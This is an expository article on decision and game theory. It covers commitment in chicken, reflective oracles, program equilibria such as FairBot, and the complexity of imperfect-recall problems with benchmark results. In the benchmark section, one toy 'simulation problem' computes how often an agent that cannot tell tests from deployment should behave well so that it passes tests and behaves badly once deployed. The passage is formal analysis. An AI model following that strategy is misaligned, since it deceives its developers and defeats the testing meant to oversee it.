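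In longer games, many equilibria can return. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes a chain store that faces possible entrants in 20 markets, one after another. In the last market, the store would gain nothing by fighting an entrant, so it would share the market. It therefore has no reason to fight in the 19th market to build a reputation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, every rival enters and the store never fights. It is also a Nash equilibrium for the store to plan to fight every entrant and for no rival to enter. A UDT store might choose that plan, but if its rivals had already decided to enter regardless, it would earn less in every market than it would by sharing.

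### Soto's argument

Martín Soto argued that updatelessness does not solve this problem, although some people have suggested that superintelligent AI systems will avoid such conflicts by being updateless. In the game of chicken, a driver who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this will go straight. Committing to go straight saves the driver from having to swerve, but leads to a crash if the other driver has made the same commitment. Soto regards this as a basic trade-off between responding to information and influencing others.

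With the payoffs above, going straight is better than swerving if the other driver is more than 90% likely to swerve. If two agents both start with that belief, going straight is the best policy according to each agent's prior, and they crash. An agent might avoid this by thinking harder about its opponent before committing. But it may fear that it would swerve if it became convinced the opponent will go straight, and that the opponent could predict and exploit this. So whether further thought looks worthwhile also depends on the prior.

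Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information, because they can respond to it in whatever way their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed that they can learn anything they like. He thought the hard part was deciding in advance which actions should depend on what they learn. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and may choose policies that work badly together. He knew of no rule that would be right for every prior.

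A commenter proposed that a driver facing an opponent committed to going straight should also go straight often enough to make the commitment unprofitable. In this game, going straight with a probability just above 1/11 lowers the committed driver's expected payoff below 0, which is what each driver gets if both swerve. This policy lowers the expected payoff of the driver who uses it by about 0.8 compared with always swerving, so it makes sense only if it deters others. Soto replied that an opponent might respond by punishing this policy in turn, and that whether the policy is worth adopting depends, again, on the prior.

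### Reflective and cooperative oracles

Agents with different aims can reach equilibrium if they have a consistent way to predict one another, but ordinary programs don't always have one. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins otherwise. If both players were deterministic programs that predicted each other perfectly, whichever was about to lose would change its choice, so no pair of predictions could be right.

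Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoided this by letting programs consult an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A program gives the oracle a program $M$, which may itself use the oracle, and a probability $p$. The oracle answers 1 if $M$ returns 1 with probability above $p$, and 0 if the probability is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may randomise. For example, suppose $M$ queries the oracle about itself with $p = 1/2$, then returns 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. The oracle can answer 1 half the time. $M$ then returns 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to randomise.

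An agent that follows CDT can use such an oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, with utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ be the expected utilities of the actions, given how the other agents behave. The agent constructs a program that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2},$$

asks whether this is above one half, and takes the action whose number the oracle returns. The probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents who choose this way play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that leads them to it.

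In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, divided by 5, and with defection as action 1, the program returns 1 with probability 0.7 if the other player cooperates and 0.6 if the other defects. Both probabilities are above one half, so the oracle always answers 1 and both players defect. In a stag hunt, both hunters maximise expected utility, but the oracle they share determines whether they reach the equilibrium where both hunt stag or the one where both hunt hares. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this approach to players who learn about each other, and shows that they eventually come close to an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to see what could justify assuming that all players use the same reflective oracle.

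Demski cited reflective oracles to Slepnev as evidence that decision theory might explain game theory, because agents with access to them reach a Nash equilibrium when each maximises its own expected utility. Slepnev had once been excited about them for a similar reason. He lost interest when he realised that an oracle would need "a will of its own", pulling players towards better outcomes, to get them beyond mutual defection. That seemed to him to impose a solution on the players instead of deriving one from their choices.

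Cooperative oracles are meant to select good equilibria. Demski described a version in which agents still maximise expected utility in the ordinary way, but reach an equilibrium that is close to Pareto optimal among the Nash equilibria. An equilibrium is Pareto optimal in this sense if no other equilibrium is better for some players without being worse for others. Two hunters with such an oracle would catch the stag. In any common-interest game, an exactly Pareto-optimal equilibrium is also an optimal policy, since every optimal combination of strategies is an equilibrium. But in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so the oracle has no better one to select. The friends choosing between a concert and a film have two Pareto-optimal equilibria, and each friend prefers a different one.

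### Correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann's concept of correlated equilibrium lets players base their actions on related signals. Each player receives a recommendation, and nobody gains by disobeying while the others obey. In chicken, a fair coin could decide which driver is told to go straight and which is told to swerve. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and one told to swerve knows that the other will go straight, so both obey. They never crash, and each gets an average payoff of 0. Without signals, the only equilibrium in which both drivers behave alike is for each to go straight a tenth of the time, which gives each an average payoff of −0.1.

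Aumann showed that players who share a prior, and who all know that each of them maximises expected utility, will play a correlated equilibrium. Demski offered this to Slepnev as a second way to derive game theory from individual rationality. Correlated equilibrium does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player instructed to cooperate would gain by defecting, whatever the signal implied about the other player's action. But signals can help copies that would otherwise have to act alike. In the averaged game where a lone defector gets 7, using a coin flip to assign cooperation to one copy and defection to the other would raise their expected utility from about 3.08 to 3.5.

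### Letting programs play

Selfish players can reach mutual cooperation in equilibrium if they play a different game, which Moshe Tennenholtz considered in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no player can "unilaterally change their program" to get a better payoff (*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, 2025).

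The simplest example for the prisoner's dilemma is CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects, and that player gets at most 1. A player who could change only their action would gain by defecting, but changing the action requires changing the program, which makes the other program defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs, though not of the original game.

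CliqueBot fails if the players write the same idea in slightly different code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes two programs that avoid this. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though whether each cooperates depends on what it can prove about the other. If a proof that they both cooperate exists, they will cooperate, and the proof system can prove this conditional statement. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself, so each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues note that the result also holds when the length of proofs is limited, if the limit is large enough. They add that a pair of these limited programs is an equilibrium because neither will cooperate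 with a program that defects against it.

The other program, εGroundedFairBot, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two of them meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating, and each earlier run in the chain copies it. With ε at 1%, a chain averages 100 runs, including the first. A player who submits a program that always defects gets only 1.04 against εGroundedFairBot, compared with 3 for submitting εGroundedFairBot too.

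These constructions add equilibria but don't remove the bad one, in which both players defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium without randomisation in the original game is also a program equilibrium, since each player can submit a program that ignores its opponent. Two programs that always defect are therefore in equilibrium. A player who expects to meet such a program loses nothing by submitting CliqueBot instead, so submitting CliqueBot is safer than hunting a stag. But two players who submit different versions of CliqueBot get only 1 each.

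Programs that look for proofs also have trouble in other games. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* studies a class of such programs, called modal agents. They do well in the prisoner's dilemma, where it is a strong equilibrium for one player to use FairBot and the other to use PrudentBot, a variant that exploits programs that always cooperate. But matching pennies between modal agents has no Nash equilibrium, even if the players choose their programs at random, because for any way of choosing them, the opponent can find a program that wins almost every time. Equilibria do exist if the programs themselves can randomise, but it remained an open question whether every such game has one that is Pareto optimal.

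Slepnev had predicted something like this months before the first paper on modal combat came out, when he told an enthusiastic colleague that modal combat would lead to "a zoo of solutions" and not to one best solution. He thought later work had proved him right. Demski also considered that outcome quite likely, though he had recently become more hopeful. Slepnev did not think game theory would ever reduce to decision theory, and said he could not even imagine a workable approach. He said his claim about common-interest games was meant to mark off the problems that decision theory can solve alone.

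## Computing the best equilibrium: benchmark problems with imperfect recall

Slepnev's rule is that players with a common aim should follow the best equilibrium, but it does not include a method for finding it. An agent that cannot randomise can easily check whether its policy is an EDT equilibrium, because few other policies differ from it at only one observation. To check whether the policy is optimal, the agent may have to compare it with every other policy. If an agent remembers everything, sees one of two things at each of ten steps and has two possible actions, it can face over a thousand situations, so it has more than $10^{300}$ deterministic policies.

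The two checks can give different results even in a small problem. Suppose an agent has four possible observations, A, B, C and D, arranged in a ring. An experimenter picks one of the four pairs of neighbours at random and shows the agent one member of the pair. The agent answers "red" or "blue", forgets what happened, and then does the same for the other member. It gets \$4 if its two answers differ, so its expected payment is \$1 times the number of neighbouring pairs on which its policy gives different answers. The best policy alternates red and blue round the ring and is worth \$4. Answering "red" on A and B and "blue" on C and D is worth only \$2, but no change at a single observation improves it. For example, if the agent switches to "blue" on A, then A differs from B but no longer from D.

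Replacing the ring with an arbitrary network gives the maximum cut problem, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The agent can always reach an equilibrium by making improvements one at a time until none is left, but this may take an enormous number of steps if different pairs have different rewards. Tewolde and colleagues used this step-by-step version of the problem to show how hard finding an EDT equilibrium can be.

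### Policies as points and utility as a polynomial

Every finite problem with one forgetful agent amounts to maximising a polynomial. A policy assigns a list of action probabilities to each observation. For an observation with $m$ actions, the possible lists form a probability simplex, the set of all lists of $m$ non-negative numbers that add up to 1. It is a line segment for two actions and a triangle for three. The ex ante expected utility is a sum with one term for each possible course of events. Each term is the utility at the end multiplied by the probabilities of all the actions and chance events along the way. If an observation can occur twice, the sum can contain squares, as in the driver's $4p-3p^2$.

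The translation also works in reverse. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* gives the example of maximising $2x^2y-3xyz$, where each variable lies between 0 and 1. The corresponding agent has three possible observations, at which it chooses "left" with probabilities $x$, $y$ and $z$ respectively. A fair coin decides whether it meets the first observation twice and the second once, or each of the three once. If it always chooses "left", it gets 4 in the first case and −6 in the second. Otherwise it gets nothing. A general method for finding optimal policies would therefore also maximise any polynomial whose variables each lie between 0 and 1.

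Mathematicians have a standard test for points that might maximise a function under constraints. A Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, or KKT point, is one from which no permitted direction of movement raises the function at a positive rate. For a policy $\pi$, this means that each observation $o$ has a number $\kappa_o$ such that

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial \pi(a\mid o)}=\kappa_o\ \text{ if }\pi(a\mid o)>0,\qquad \frac{\partial U}{\partial \pi(a\mid o)}\le\kappa_o\ \text{ if }\pi(a\mid o)=0.$$

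*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that the CDT equilibria are exactly the KKT points of this maximisation problem. The derivative with respect to an action's probability is the sum $V(a)$ from the definition of a CDT equilibrium, so both conditions require the agent to use only actions with the highest $V$.

A KKT point need not even be a local maximum. In an example from the same paper, an agent chooses L, C or R. If it chooses L, it faces the same choice again without remembering the first. At another observation, it chooses X or Y. It gets 5 for L followed by R and X, 1 for choosing R the first time and then Y, and nothing otherwise. If $l$, $r$, $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities of L, R, X and Y, its ex ante expected utility is $5lrx+ry$.

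| Policy | Ex ante expected utility | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **L or R with equal probability, then X** | 1.25 | optimal |
| **R, then Y** | 1 | EDT equilibrium, but not optimal |
| **C, then X** | 0 | CDT equilibrium, but not an EDT equilibrium |

Under the last policy, every derivative is zero. The agent cannot earn the 5 by deviating only once, because it would have to choose L on one occasion and R on the next. But if it shifts a small probability $\varepsilon$ from C to L and R in equal parts, it gains $5\varepsilon^2/4$. An arbitrarily small change of policy can therefore improve on some CDT equilibria.

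### How hard each task is

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with their size. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. A yes-or-no question is in NP if an algorithm can quickly verify a "yes" given suitable evidence, and the NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP. PLS contains problems of finding a solution that no single step improves, such as the local-search version of maximum cut. CLS contains similar problems in which the solution can vary continuously. Most researchers believe that PLS and CLS both contain problems outside P, and that CLS is the easier of the two.

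Tewolde and colleagues combine their results with earlier ones. High precision means that the permitted error may be exponentially small relative to the size of the problem, and low precision that it may shrink only as a power of the size:

| Task | High precision | Low precision |
|---|---|---|
| **Decide whether some policy reaches a target expected utility** | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| **Find an EDT equilibrium** | PLS-complete | in P |
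| **Find a CDT equilibrium** | CLS-complete | in P |

The results for EDT equilibria assume a fixed limit on the number of actions at each observation. Without that limit, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an EDT equilibrium even to low precision unless NP equals ZPP, the class of questions that a randomised algorithm answers without error in polynomial expected time. In a problem with a single observation, an EDT equilibrium is an optimal policy, so finding one means maximising a polynomial over a simplex, which is already hard.

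All these results concern approximations, because some simple problems have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which no computer can write out in full. Deciding exactly whether some policy reaches a target is complete for the class $\exists\mathbb{R}$, which is at least as hard as NP. This class contains questions about whether any real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities. Even with a margin of error, it is NP-complete to decide whether some policy reaches the target or all fall short by a fixed amount, for any amount below one eighth of the range of utilities.

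*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard even when no observation can recur and every course of events has at most three steps. So forgetting whether one has already faced a choice is not the only source of difficulty. Deciding whether some CDT equilibrium reaches a target value is also NP-hard, because the best CDT equilibrium is an optimal policy.

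When several forgetful players have different aims, deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is probably harder than any problem in NP. Finding a CDT equilibrium is only about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium among players who forget nothing. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes CDT more suitable for agents with limited computing power. One reason for caution is that an agent can verify with a few derivatives that the last policy in the example above is a CDT equilibrium, even though that policy is worth nothing.

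### Testing the methods on 61 problems

These results describe the hardest cases, and typical problems may be much easier. In February 2026, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* introduced the first set of benchmark problems of this kind, with three families:

- In 20 simulation problems, a developer tests an agent in simulation before deploying it, and the agent cannot tell tests from deployment.
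- In 23 detection problems, an agent looks for members of hidden groups in a network and must forget everyone it selected who turned out not to belong. One version is the game of Battleship with a player who forgets every miss.
- In 18 random problems, the computer generates the structure at random and draws each final payoff between 0 and 1.

The number of points in the tree of possible events ranges from 86 to about 23 million.

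The simplest simulation problem shows what the algorithms are looking for. An agent gets 10 if it behaves badly once deployed and 1 if it behaves well. The developer runs a test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, runs a second with the same probability. An agent that fails a test gets nothing. If it behaves well with probability $g$ every time, its expected utility is

$$U(g)=(10-9g)(0.2+0.16g+0.64g^2).$$

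The optimal policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.43. Always behaving badly is also a CDT equilibrium, but is worth only 2. An algorithm that follows the slope of $U$ upwards will end at this worse equilibrium if it starts with $g$ below the turning point at about 0.02, and at the optimum if it starts above it.

The study compared eight algorithms. One, Gurobi, is a commercial program that searches for a global optimum and can prove that it has found one. The other seven follow derivatives and look only for CDT equilibria. Three of these are forms of gradient ascent (the paper calls it gradient descent), which repeatedly moves the policy in the direction that increases expected utility fastest and then returns it to the nearest valid probabilities. One of the three, AMSGrad, adjusts its step size based on past derivatives.

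The remaining four are forms of regret matching, which researchers had used mainly for two-player games of pure conflict, such as poker. Here a separate learner at each observation keeps a running total $r_a$ for each action $a$. If $x_b$ is the current probability of action $b$, the learner updates the total and then sets new probabilities:

$$r_a\leftarrow r_a+V(a)-\sum_b x_bV(b),\qquad x_a\leftarrow\frac{\max(r_a,0)}{\sum_b\max(r_b,0)}.$$

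If no total is positive, the learner keeps the old probabilities. An action becomes more likely if it would have done better than the policy so far. The RM+ variant resets negative totals to zero after every step. These learners resemble the separate players of the equilibrium reading, since each adjusts only its own choice and all raise the same utility.

The researchers ran each of the seven methods from 12 random starting points and reported the median result. They stopped a run when it was very close to a CDT equilibrium, after 6,000 steps, or after four hours (twelve for the three largest detection problems). They also tried several settings for each form of gradient ascent and reported the one that converged best, whereas regret matching has no settings to tune. A selection of the results gives the expected utility found and the time taken:

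| Problem | Gurobi | Basic gradient ascent | AMSGrad | RM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation, 13,000 points** | 10.38 in 4 min 21 s | 10.38 in 0.7 s | 10.38 in 4.1 s | 10.38 in 1.0 s |
| **Simulation, 4 million** | no policy found | 14.01 in 45 min | 14.01 in 21 min | 14.01 in 7 min |
| **Detection, 2.2 million** | no policy found | 16.20, unfinished | 15.87 in 23 min | 16.36 in 3 h 13 min |
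| **Random, 35,000** | 1.00, unfinished | 0.95 in 3.9 s | 0.92 in 0.9 s | 0.92 in 1.2 s |
| **Random, 23 million** | no policy found | 0.94 in 3 h 37 min | 0.97 in 13 min | 0.96 in 23 min |

Gurobi finished only 28% of the problems, and those were all fairly small. AMSGrad reached a CDT equilibrium most reliably, in 98% of problems, compared with 90% for RM+ and 72% for basic gradient ascent. But RM+ most often matched the best value found by any method, in 70% of problems, compared with 61% for AMSGrad and 44% for basic gradient ascent. The researchers suspect that regret matching benefits from regulating its own step sizes.

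How close these equilibria are to optimal depends on the family of problems. In the paper's main results, Gurobi solved six simulation and detection problems, and all the other methods found the optimum in each. These methods did less well on random problems. In the one with 35,000 points, Gurobi found a policy worth 1.00, the highest possible value to two decimals, while the others found policies worth between 0.92 and 0.95. In another, with 42,000 points, Gurobi's best policy was worth 0.69 and the others' were worth between 0.55 and 0.65. Nobody knows the optimum for the largest problems, so the results for those show only which method did best.

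The paper also constructs problems in which all seven methods usually do badly. One is to maximise $(x^{10}-0.1)^2/0.1$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. The function falls from 0.1 at $x=0$ until $x$ is about 0.79, then rises to its maximum of 8.1 at $x=1$. A run that starts below about 0.79 ends at 0, so a random starting point leads to the bad equilibrium about 79% of the time. Raising the power of $x$ can bring the chance of failure as close to 1 as one likes.

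### What a local optimum guarantees in a symmetric team

By Armstrong's theorem, discussed in the section on the charity vote, if such a local method finds a common strategy that is a local optimum for identical players, that strategy is also a Nash equilibrium. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, a 2022 paper by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, reports a result of this kind. "Global" here means that no player can gain by changing its own strategy, however large the change. The equilibrium need not be the best one, as the "yea" policy in the charity vote shows.

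The guarantee also does not cover joint changes in which the players do different things. Suppose two players with two actions each are at a symmetric local optimum where both randomise. Each is indifferent between its actions, so if they change their probabilities by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, their expected utility changes by exactly $h\delta_1\delta_2$ for some number $h$. This number cannot be positive, because the players could then gain by changing their probabilities by the same amount, and the strategy would not be a local optimum. So unless $h$ is zero, it is negative, and the players can gain by changing their probabilities in opposite directions. When Dai's two copies both randomised evenly, for example, $h$ was $-20$.

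### When every equilibrium is optimal

Separate choices are enough if the game has no bad equilibria. Radner's 1962 result on teams, mentioned earlier, gives one condition: the common payoff should be concave, meaning that the payoff halfway between any two joint choices is at least the average of their payoffs. Suppose that two team members choose amounts $x$ and $y$, neither of which can be negative, and their payoff is

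$$4x+4y-x^2-y^2-cxy.$$

If $c=1$, the payoff is concave, and the only equilibrium is for both members to choose 4/3, which is optimal and yields 5.33. If $c=3$, the payoff is still concave in each member's own choice but not in both together. Both choosing 0.8 is an equilibrium that yields 3.2, but they get 4 if one chooses 2 and the other 0.

The payoff must also be smooth. If two people each choose a number from 0 to 1 and both receive the smaller one, the payoff is concave, but both choosing 0 is an equilibrium because neither can raise the smaller number alone.

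Concavity is a demanding condition for agents that choose between a few actions. If no observation can occur twice in the same course of events, expected utility is linear in the probabilities at each observation, and any product of probabilities from two observations makes it curve upwards in some direction. It is therefore concave only if it is affine, that is, a constant plus a separate linear term for each observation. In the symmetric version of counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent that pays with probability $p$ on heads and $q$ on tails has an ex ante expected utility of $4950p+4950q$. This is affine, so the problem's only equilibrium is optimal. The expected payment in the coin problem is not affine, because it contains the product $30pq$.

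UDT1.01, a 2024 version of the theory intended to be computable, starts from environments in which the probability of each next observation is an affine function of the agent's policy. In these environments, the effect of an action in one situation on what happens in another does not depend on the rest of the policy. Without this restriction, an environment could reward exactly one policy and punish all others, and an agent could find that policy only with prior information or an exhaustive search.

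Affine probabilities do not guarantee affine utility, however. Suppose that an agent can take a safe payoff of 0.5 or fight a monster, which pays 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability $p$ with which the agent fights. The expected utility is

$$0.5(1-p)+p(1-p)=0.5+0.5p-p^2,$$

which is highest at $p=1/4$, where it equals 0.5625. The agent can find this policy by local reasoning. It estimates its own probability of fighting, asks whether fighting slightly more often would help, and acts accordingly. It fights if the estimate is below 1/4 and plays safe if it is above. If it keeps learning to predict itself, its estimate should settle near 1/4, and it should fight about a quarter of the time.

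This works because the problem has only one local optimum. In general, UDT1.01 relies on the hope that gradient ascent rarely gets stuck when a policy has very many adjustable probabilities. The benchmark gives this hope some support, since local methods often came close to the best known values. But they stopped short in several random problems, and in the charity vote, a group that starts near "yea" will stay there.

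A weaker condition can still bound the losses at equilibria that are not optimal. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* uses one called smoothness (unrelated to the smooth payoffs above), which it adapts from research on how much selfish behaviour harms a group. The same paper shows that a better memory can make a single agent's equilibrium worse. This can happen to the driver in Dai's modified problem, who gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for passing both. If she cannot tell the exits apart, her only EDT equilibrium is to continue, for a payoff of 2. If she can, leaving at both is also an EDT equilibrium, with a payoff of 1. Continuing past the first exit would not help because she would leave at the second and get 0, and changing her choice at the second makes no difference because she never reaches it. A better memory cannot lower the payoff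 of an optimal policy, since the driver can always ignore what she remembers.

### Continuous rules and shared randomness

Even players who know which equilibrium is best may fail to reach it if their information differs slightly. In *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, Taylor considers two players who each choose X or Y. They get 1 if both choose X, $u$ if both choose Y, and nothing if they choose differently, where $u$ is between 0 and 2. Each player sees only an estimate of $u$, drawn independently and at random within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the true value. The obvious rule is to choose Y if the estimate is above 1 and X otherwise. But if $u$ is very close to 1, one player's estimate may be above 1 and the other's below, so they choose differently and get nothing.

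Taylor proved that no other rule solves the problem if the players randomise independently. Because of the noise, a player's overall probability of choosing Y changes continuously with $u$. When $u=0$, the players get at most 0.5 instead of 1 if the first player chooses Y at least half the time. When $u=2$, they get at most 1.5 instead of 2 if the first player chooses Y at most half the time. If neither condition holds, the first player chooses Y exactly half the time at some value of $u$ in between, so the players choose differently half the time whatever the second player does. In every case, they lose at least 0.5 at some value of $u$.

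A shared random number, which both players see after making their estimates, removes most of this loss. For example, they can use it to pick a common threshold between 1 and 1.02, and each chooses Y if their own estimate is above it. If $\varepsilon=0.0001$, their estimates are at most 0.0002 apart, so the threshold falls between them at most 1% of the time. They lose at most about 0.03 on average, whatever the value of $u$.

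Commenters asked why the players could not agree on a fixed threshold in advance. Any fixed threshold causes trouble for some value of $u$, whereas a random threshold is unlikely to cause trouble for any given value. Players with a reliable prior over $u$ could choose a fixed threshold that seldom caused trouble, and would not need to randomise. Shared randomness therefore matters for players who want a guarantee for every $u$, for instance because an adversary might choose it. A UDT agent that trusts its prior does not need that guarantee.

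Taylor saw another obstacle to deriving good joint behaviour from individual choices. The optimal policy jumps from X to Y as $u$ passes 1, so a continuous rule has to pass through bad policies between them. The argument applies, with or without noise, to any players whose probabilities vary continuously with $u$.

She extended the solution to all common-interest games with finitely many strategies. The players list every joint strategy $s$ and give it a probability proportional to $e^{U(s)/T}$, where a lower $T$ puts more weight on the best ones. They use the shared random number to pick a joint strategy, and each plays their own part. If their estimates of $U$ differ slightly, the probabilities differ slightly too, so they usually pick the same joint strategy. As the estimates become more accurate, the players can lower $T$, and their expected loss approaches zero. The players must agree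 on how to order the list, just as the agents had to agree on how to break ties between mappings. The list may also be far too long to write out.

### Coordinating by sampling

Players can avoid writing out the list by sampling from it. In August 2018, Taylor followed up her argument with the post *Reducing collective rationality to individual optimization in common-payoff games using MCMC*. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods draw samples from a complicated distribution by making many small random changes.

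In Gibbs sampling, a standard method, the players start with any joint strategy and repeatedly pick one player at random to reconsider. That player takes the other choices as fixed and selects each action with a probability proportional to $e^{U/T}$, where $U$ is the utility of the resulting joint strategy. This favours better actions but sometimes picks a worse one. Although the players revise their choices individually, in the long run each joint strategy appears with a probability proportional to its own $e^{U/T}$, as in Taylor's solution.

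In the coin problem, the players on heads and tails would be stuck at "10 on either side" if they accepted only improvements. With sampling, one of them eventually switches to "20" by chance, and the other may then follow. In the long run, they spend about 85% of the time at "20 on either side" at $T=5$, and more than 99% at $T=2$. But a lower $T$ makes the first switch less likely. Starting from "10 on either side", they need about 18 revisions on average to reach the better equilibrium at $T=5$, about 300 at $T=2$ and about 44,000 at $T=1$.

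To use this method without communicating, the players must all simulate the same sequence of revisions with the same random numbers. If each used their own, one might stop at "10" and another at "20". The hardness results also apply to sampling, so in some problems the number of revisions needed to find a near-optimal policy must grow faster than any power of the problem's size, unless efficient randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP.
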